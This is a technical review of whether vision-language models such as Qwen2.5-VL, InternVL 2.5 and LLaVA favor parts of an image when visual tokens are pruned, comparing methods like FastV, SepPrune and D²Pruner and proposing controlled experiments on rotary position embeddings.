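Papers on newer models often state that attention scores favor the bottom of the image, but they mostly cite measurements from LLaVA, so for many model families the bias is an assumption. A map of attention or of retained tokens shows directly whether a model has a position bias and which part of the image it favors. Such maps exist for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL 2.5, and they show a preference for the edges of the image, not specifically the bottom. An accuracy gain from removing positional information from the score is weaker evidence, because it shows that this information lowered accuracy but not which part of the image it favored.

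### SepPrune's test on Qwen2.5-VL

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *SepPrune* that RoPE makes pruning keep tokens from the bottom of the image and drop those from the top. Their evidence from Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an accuracy comparison, which can't show whether pruning favors the bottom or the top. They cite Endo and colleagues, who worked with a LLaVA-type model, for the claim that the preference fades in deeper layers.

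SepPrune ranks the visual tokens before the language model starts. It takes the special token that marks the end of the image, turns it into a query with the first layer's query matrix, and compares it with the visual tokens' keys without applying RoPE. The tokens with the highest scores enter the language model with their original position numbers. In the ablation, SepPrune drops 80.2 per cent of the visual tokens:

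| Selection | MME | TextVQA | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 2,304 | 84.8 | 46.8 |
| SepPrune | 2,306 | 83.4 | 43.9 |
| SepPrune with RoPE in the score | 2,224 | 76.2 | 40.0 |
| Query from the last prompt token | 2,296 | 82.8 | 42.8 |
| Query from the marker before the image | 2,292 | 82.9 | 41.7 |
| FastV | 2,238 | 81.5 | 39.0 |

Putting the rotation back lowers the TextVQA score by 7.2 points, far more than changing the query does. The comparison is also cleaner than most because the two attention scores differ only in the rotation. The causal mask and the attention sinks that form inside the language model can't affect first-layer queries and keys.

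But this also means that the query is the same for every image and question. Wang and colleagues prefer the marker after the image because the causal mask lets it attend to all the patches, but it has not yet attended to anything when SepPrune takes its score. SepPrune in effect measures how well each patch matches one fixed vector per head. The same is probably true when the query is the last prompt token, because chat formats usually end with the same token whatever the user asks. This would explain why the choice of query matters so little. FastV takes its score after two layers of attention, so the ablation doesn't show what removing RoPE would do to FastV on this model.

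Distance decay is also a doubtful explanation for the loss. The end marker directly follows the image, so under M-RoPE the rows of a 24-row image are 1 to 24 steps away from it on the height axis. With a rotary base of 1,000,000, the mean-cosine curve falls by only 0.01 from the bottom row to the top, and by 0.03 for an image with 40 rows. At the logit scale that would reproduce LLaVA's bias, the bottom row would get 4 to 12 per cent more attention than the top row.

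The rotation can also hurt the ranking without favoring any part of the image. All patches are equally far from the marker on the time axis, but that distance equals the longer side of the image, which is enough for the fastest time planes to turn several times. This changes how well each key matches the query, by an amount that depends on the key's content. An equal-position score would keep this offset, so it would show how much of the 7.2 points comes from it.

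A further possibility is specific to the language model. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 add a learned constant vector β to every key, which Llama models don't. If *x* is the input vector of a patch, *W* the key matrix and $R_\Delta$ the rotation for the patch's distance from the query, the logit becomes

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\left(q^\top R_\Delta W x + q^\top R_\Delta \beta\right)$$

For a given query, the second term depends only on the patch's position, and it can favor any part of the image, depending on the learned values. Without the rotation, it is the same for every patch and doesn't affect the ranking. This might be why removing RoPE helped on Qwen2.5-VL but lowered FastV's average on LLaVA-1.5 in Zhao and colleagues' test, although the two experiments also differ in layer, query and benchmarks.

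### Attention maps for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL 2.5

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in the preprint of *D2Pruner*. They averaged attention maps over 1,000 COCO photographs for several models. LLaVA's average attention was highest at the bottom of the image, as in earlier work. InternVL and QwenVL showed "a pronounced preference for tokens near the image periphery". Judging by the paper's citations, the InternVL and QwenVL models were InternVL 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

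The content of the photographs probably doesn't explain the preference for the top and side edges, because the main objects in COCO pictures tend to be near the center. Distance decay doesn't predict this preference either. Attention sinks are a better candidate, since they tend to form in uniform areas, which are common near the edges of photographs. The vision encoder may also treat border patches differently because they have fewer neighbors.

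Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their position embeddings. They say LLaVA's absolute embeddings lead to a preference for the bottom of the image, and the rotary embeddings of InternVL and QwenVL lead to a preference for the edges. This can't be right as a description of the language models, because LLaVA's language model also uses rotary embeddings. LLaVA's absolute embeddings are in its vision encoder.

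Grouping the models by the language model's position scheme doesn't explain their patterns either. LLaVA and InternVL 2.5 both use 1D RoPE but have different patterns, and InternVL 2.5's pattern is similar to that of Qwen2.5-VL, which uses a different scheme. If the maps are representative, the scheme alone doesn't determine where the attention goes.

The maps give no slope or ratio to compare with LLaVA's, and both models accept images of varying size, so the maps need resizing before they can be averaged. InternVL 2.5 also cuts images into tiles, and if its map combines several tiles, it would not show a preference for late ones. Zhang and colleagues left the finding about the periphery and its explanation out of the published version, where they say only that the bias takes "diverse forms" across models. The result is therefore best treated as provisional until someone repeats it and reports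 numbers.

If attention were higher at the edges of the map, an exponential curve fitted along the sequence would be almost flat and would leave the bias in place. PosPrune's cubic curve could represent higher attention in the top and bottom rows, but not at the left and right edges, which recur in every row. D²Pruner divides by the whole map, so it could correct all four sides.

### What FastV's accuracy suggests about Qwen2.5-VL

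If FastV kept mostly the bottom of the image in Qwen2.5-VL, as it does in Endo and colleagues' model, it should do badly at reading text, because text can be anywhere in a photograph. Their model lost 42 per cent of its TextVQA accuracy when FastV dropped 75 per cent of the image tokens. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues report a loss of 2 per cent with the same share dropped, from 76.2 to 74.7, and SepPrune's results imply a loss of 4 per cent with about 80 per cent dropped. Wang and colleagues, who developed PosPrune, report a larger loss of 11 per cent, from 74.1 to 66.2.

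If pruning had kept tokens from only one band of the image, all three losses would have been much larger, unless the prompts contained text from a recognition system, which hid similar losses in earlier LLaVA tests. Qwen2.5-VL also uses more tokens for large images. It turns a 1,024 × 768 pixel photograph into about 1,000 visual tokens, so keeping a fifth leaves about 200, more than the 182 that FastV kept in Endo and colleagues' model.

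On this model, FastV even does better on tests of reading text than DivPrune, which selects a varied set of tokens without using the question. In SepPrune's comparison, with 80.2 per cent of the tokens dropped, FastV scores 81.5 on TextVQA to DivPrune's 76.0, and 70.9 on ChartQA to DivPrune's 65.1. But Zhang and colleagues find DivPrune ahead on DocVQA, a test with scanned documents, by 73.9 to 71.3 with a quarter of the tokens kept and by 49.3 to 36.9 with a tenth kept. A page of text has few areas that a method can safely ignore, so covering the image evenly probably matters more there.

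Localization is more sensitive to coverage, and Qwen2.5-VL does show a problem here. Sun and colleagues compared FastV with the window version, which gives each part of the image a quota of tokens. The figures are percentages of the unpruned model's performance. The methods kept 53 or 54 per cent of the tokens on the first three models and 30 per cent on LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Localization, FastV | Localization, windows | General tasks, FastV | General tasks, windows |
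|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.7 | 91.0 | 98.4 | 96.9 |
| InternVL 2.5-8B | 90.1 | 86.0 | 97.0 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 96.7 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | – | 99.3 | 100.3 |

The quotas recover about two fifths of the localization accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL loses with FastV. FastV must therefore keep too many tokens in some part of the image, though not necessarily the bottom. These tokens could be near the edges, leaving gaps in the middle, or clustered around one striking object in each image.

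Sun and colleagues got a similar result in another test, where they added their reference tokens, which they choose purely by position, to FastV's selection. On RefCOCO's testA split, the score rose from 74.4 to 82.1, compared with 82.9 for the window version and 92.2 without pruning. Some of the gain may come from keeping more tokens.

On general tasks, the windows raised LLaVA-1.5's average by a point but lowered the averages of the other three models by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Wen and colleagues argued that LLaVA-1.5's gain from windows is a sign of position bias. If the same reasoning applies to the other three families, the bias either does no net harm on general tasks there or does less harm than a fixed quota.

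FastV's effect also varies within the Qwen2.5-VL family. With the same settings, it keeps 91 per cent of the unpruned testA score on the 3B model and 81 per cent on the 7B and 32B models. All three models use the same position scheme, so the scheme alone can't explain the difference.

How a method numbers its tokens can matter more than all of this. Sun and colleagues ran SparseVLM on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about half the tokens. The usual version, which merges discarded tokens and has to assign new position numbers, kept 15.3 per cent of the localization performance and 99.6 per cent of the general performance. Without merging, the figures were 76.1 and 94.9 per cent. A sharp drop on RefCOCO is therefore no better evidence of position bias in Qwen models than in LLaVA.

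### Tiles and thumbnails in InternVL

The layout of InternVL's input might explain why the window version did worse than plain FastV on localization. InternVL represents each tile with 256 tokens and puts the thumbnail last, so a bias toward late tokens would keep more of the thumbnail's tokens. This low-resolution view of the whole scene is often enough to locate an object, and a quota per window would replace some of its tokens with tokens from the tiles.

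The effect of the token budget is roughly consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues report that FastV keeps 97.3 per cent of InternVL 2.5's localization performance with half of the tokens, 85.6 per cent with a quarter and only 34.5 per cent with a tenth. With six tiles, the thumbnail would make up a seventh of the tokens, so it would fit within a quarter of them but not within a tenth. However, DART, which removes duplicate tokens and doesn't rank by attention from the text, also drops sharply at the smallest budget, from 74.3 to 22.2 per cent, so the drop may simply reflect the number of tokens. Counting how many of the retained tokens belong to the thumbnail would show which explanation is correct.

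Sun and colleagues also compared two ways of ranking image tokens on InternVL 2.5. The model scored 94.2 on RefCOCO testA when their method ranked tokens by the similarity of value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, and 82.2 when it used text-to-image attention instead. The same change lowered the TextVQA score from 78.0 to 75.7 and hardly affected MMBench. They think position bias is the likely reason for the drop on RefCOCO.

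That is possible, but the two scores differ in much more than position, since one compares values and the other compares queries with keys. The selection also took place at layer 16, and LLaVA's preference for late tokens is much weaker by that depth. The method ranks tokens only within the thumbnail and then maps the result onto the tiles, so the distances are those of a single 256-token image, and a preference for one tile over another can't have contributed. Ranking the same thumbnail tokens by attention with and without RoPE would be a better test.

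On InternVL 2.5, D²Pruner keeps 94.7 per cent of localization performance with a quarter of the image tokens and 85.7 per cent with a tenth, far more than FastV. On Qwen2.5-VL, it keeps 94.4 per cent of general performance with a quarter of the tokens, while FastV keeps 88.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues tested the bias correction on its own only on LLaVA-1.5, so how much it contributes to the gains on the other two models is unknown.

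SepPrune's results on InternVL3-8B have a similar limitation. With 256 of 1,280 tokens, SepPrune keeps 93.1 per cent of the unpruned performance, FastV keeps 92.4 per cent, and CDPruner, which selects for diversity, keeps 92.9 per cent. These differences are so small that position bias can explain little of the loss, at least on these benchmarks, none of which tests localization. Wang and colleagues ran their RoPE ablation on Qwen2.5-VL, not on this model.

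### Families where the bias is mostly an assumption

Wen and colleagues tested FastV on Qwen2-VL-7B with seven general benchmarks. The model kept 94.0 per cent of its unpruned performance when FastV dropped 66.7 per cent of the image tokens, 91.0 per cent at 77.8 and 84.0 per cent at 88.9. LLaVA-1.5 kept 78.2 per cent at the highest of these ratios, so Qwen2-VL seems to lose somewhat less. However, their Qwen2-VL table doesn't include random selection or a window version of FastV, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from a biased ranking and how much from having fewer tokens.

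Qwen2-VL already merges each group of four neighboring patches into one visual token, so Wen and colleagues also tried counting this merging as part of the reduction. FastV then kept at least 99.6 per cent of the performance at every ratio. By their formula, a total reduction of 88.9 per cent requires dropping only about 22 per cent of the merged tokens. Dropping so few would probably do little harm under almost any ranking, so these results provide little evidence about position bias.

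PosPrune keeps 97.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance over eight benchmarks, compared with 94.4 per cent for FastV, and uses slightly less computation. But Wang and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B both to measure the bias curve and to test the effect of correcting it. For models with varying image sizes, they replace the token's index with its relative position in the sequence. This allows the correction to be applied to Qwen2.5-VL, but it doesn't show that the model has the same bias.

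Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B as agents that operate apps and websites. They pruned image tokens only from earlier screenshots, at the fourth layer of the language model. Random pruning was competitive, which they attribute to its even coverage of the screen. This supports keeping tokens spread out, but random pruning also avoids redundant tokens, so the result doesn't show a position bias.

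These tasks are also poorly suited to detecting distance decay. Under M-RoPE, a screenshot 70 tokens wide shifts every later token by 70 positions. If four more screenshots follow a screenshot, all its rows are several hundred positions from the last prompt token. The predicted difference between its top and bottom rows is then below 0.01 on the mean-cosine curve. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on the agent tasks first, which could have changed where the models attend.

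LLaVA-NeXT has the same kind of language model and position scheme as LLaVA-1.5 but up to five times as many visual tokens, so its bias should be stronger if distance decay is the cause. With 320 of 2,880 tokens, the model keeps 86.4 per cent of its general performance under FastV and 95.5 per cent under D²Pruner. It keeps 93.9 per cent under DART, which doesn't correct any position bias. This suggests that much of D²Pruner's lead over FastV comes from avoiding redundant tokens.

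*LLaVA-OneVision.* The evidence here is better, because Xia and colleagues' black-video correction improved accuracy even without the other parts of their method. LLaVA-OneVision numbers its tokens in one dimension but uses Qwen2 as its language model, with a rotary base of 1,000,000. The positional part of the score can therefore reduce accuracy outside the Llama 2 family too. The benchmarks use video, though, so the gain may come from choosing tokens more fairly between frames rather than within each frame.

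The original Qwen-VL (2023) compresses the image with a set of learned queries, so its visual tokens don't correspond to patches in raster order. A late token doesn't necessarily come from the bottom of the image, so the LLaVA finding can't carry over in its usual form. The D²Pruner preprint uses "QwenVL" to refer to the later Qwen2.5-VL.

### Predicted and observed bias

The mean-cosine curve gives a rough estimate of how large the bias would be in each family if distance decay were its only cause. The table's estimates are for a 50-token question and a logit of about 3.4 at distance zero, the value that would reproduce FastV's attention slope on LLaVA-1.5.

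| Model and image | Drop on the curve | Predicted ratio of attention |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 576 tokens | 0.27 | 2.5, last token to first |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 2,880 tokens | 0.44 | 4.5, last token to first |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 576 tokens | 0.18 | 1.9, last token to first |
| InternVL 2.5, thumbnail of 256 tokens | 0.13 | 1.6, last token to first |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 24 × 24 tokens | 0.04 | 1.15, bottom row to top row |

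If rotary embeddings cause the bias, Qwen2.5-VL should show only a slight preference, which fits its small losses on TextVQA but not its attention map. InternVL 2.5 is harder to explain this way. It uses 1D RoPE like LLaVA, so attention within its thumbnail should clearly favor the bottom, but the averaged map shows a preference for the periphery.

If someone found a strong preference for the bottom of the image in Qwen2.5-VL, idealized distance decay would be an unlikely cause. The causal mask, attention sinks, the vision encoder or a recency bias learned from text could produce it. Unless the attention heads relied on the fastest-rotating height planes, a learned preference that works through the rotation would also be weaker under M-RoPE, because the whole image spans only a few dozen position numbers.

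The logit of 3.4 is the weakest part of this comparison. It comes from one model and one benchmark, and the queries and keys of another language model may differ in size or alignment. If the logit were twice as large, the predicted ratio would be 1.33 instead of 1.15.

### The families side by side

The table sorts these results by the kind of evidence. "Assumed" means that the pruning result doesn't show a position bias on that model. The rotary bases come from the released model configurations, although some of the papers give 10,000 for every model.

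| Model | Language model | Position scheme | Rotary base | Image layout | Evidence for bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2 | M-RoPE, separate blocks | 1,000,000 | Native resolution | Assumed | FastV keeps 84 to 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5 | M-RoPE, separate blocks | 1,000,000 | Native resolution | Measured; accuracy gain without RoPE | Edges favored; TextVQA rises from 76.2 to 83.4 |
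| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | M-RoPE, interleaved | 5,000,000 | Native resolution | Assumed | Random pruning competitive on old screenshots |
| InternVL 2.5-8B | InternLM2.5 | 1D RoPE | 1,000,000 | Tiles, then thumbnail | Measured | Edges favored |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 1D RoPE, smaller steps for visual tokens | 1,000,000 | Tiles, then thumbnail | Assumed | SepPrune 93.1%, FastV 92.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Vicuna | 1D RoPE | 10,000 | Thumbnail and tiles | Assumed | D²Pruner 95.5%, FastV 86.4% |
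| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2 | 1D RoPE | 1,000,000 | Thumbnail and tiles; frames for video | Accuracy gain from a corrected score | Average rises from 55.8 to 57.2 on video |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | DeepSeekMoE | 1D RoPE | 10,000 | Padded thumbnail and tiles | Assumed | Windows raise localization from 96.7 to 97.8% |

### Separating the causes

No two rows of this table differ only in the position scheme. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL come closest, since both build on Qwen2, but their training data and vision encoders also differ. The amount of localization and text-reading data could matter a great deal, because training a model to find small details anywhere in an image would tend to reduce its bias toward nearby tokens.

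The models also process images differently. LLaVA-1.5 pads rectangular images, whereas Qwen2.5-VL keeps their original shape. Pruning 75 per cent of image tokens leaves 144 in LLaVA-1.5 and several hundred for a large photograph in Qwen2.5-VL. However, each Qwen2.5-VL token merges four patches, so removing one can lose more detail.

Published FastV scores also differ even for the same model. In D²Pruner's tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FastV keeps 93 per cent of the MME score with a quarter of the image tokens. In SepPrune's tests, it keeps 97 per cent with only a fifth.

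A controlled experiment would train three versions of one language model, one with 1D RoPE, one with M-RoPE in separate blocks and one with interleaved M-RoPE. M-RoPE treats text exactly as ordinary RoPE does, so all three could start from the same text-trained weights. They would use the same vision encoder and train on the same images and questions. Square images of 24 × 24 tokens, without padding, tiles or merging, would remove the differences in layout.

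Researchers would then fit Zhao and colleagues' exponential to last-token attention at the same layers in each version. With a base of 1,000,000 and the logit of 3.4, distance decay should produce a slope of about 0.62 for 1D RoPE, 0.14 for M-RoPE in separate blocks and 0.03 for the interleaved version. If the slope stayed near 0.6 in all three, the mask, the encoder or the content of the images would be more likely causes than distance decay. Repeating the training with a Llama model would show whether the key constants in Qwen2.5 matter.

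The slope would miss a preference for the edges, so the researchers should also compare attention at the edges with attention in the center. That comparison would test the finding in the D²Pruner preprint too.

Another test, which needs no training, would compute last-token attention in Qwen2.5-VL's first few layers on the same images with the true positions, with one shared position for all patches, and without any rotation. The difference between the scores with true and shared positions would give the effect of distance within the image. The difference between the scores with a shared position and without rotation would give the effect of the offset between image and text. Maps of the top-ranked tokens under each score would show whether SepPrune's gain on TextVQA comes from recovering the top of the image, as Wang and colleagues believe, or from elsewhere.
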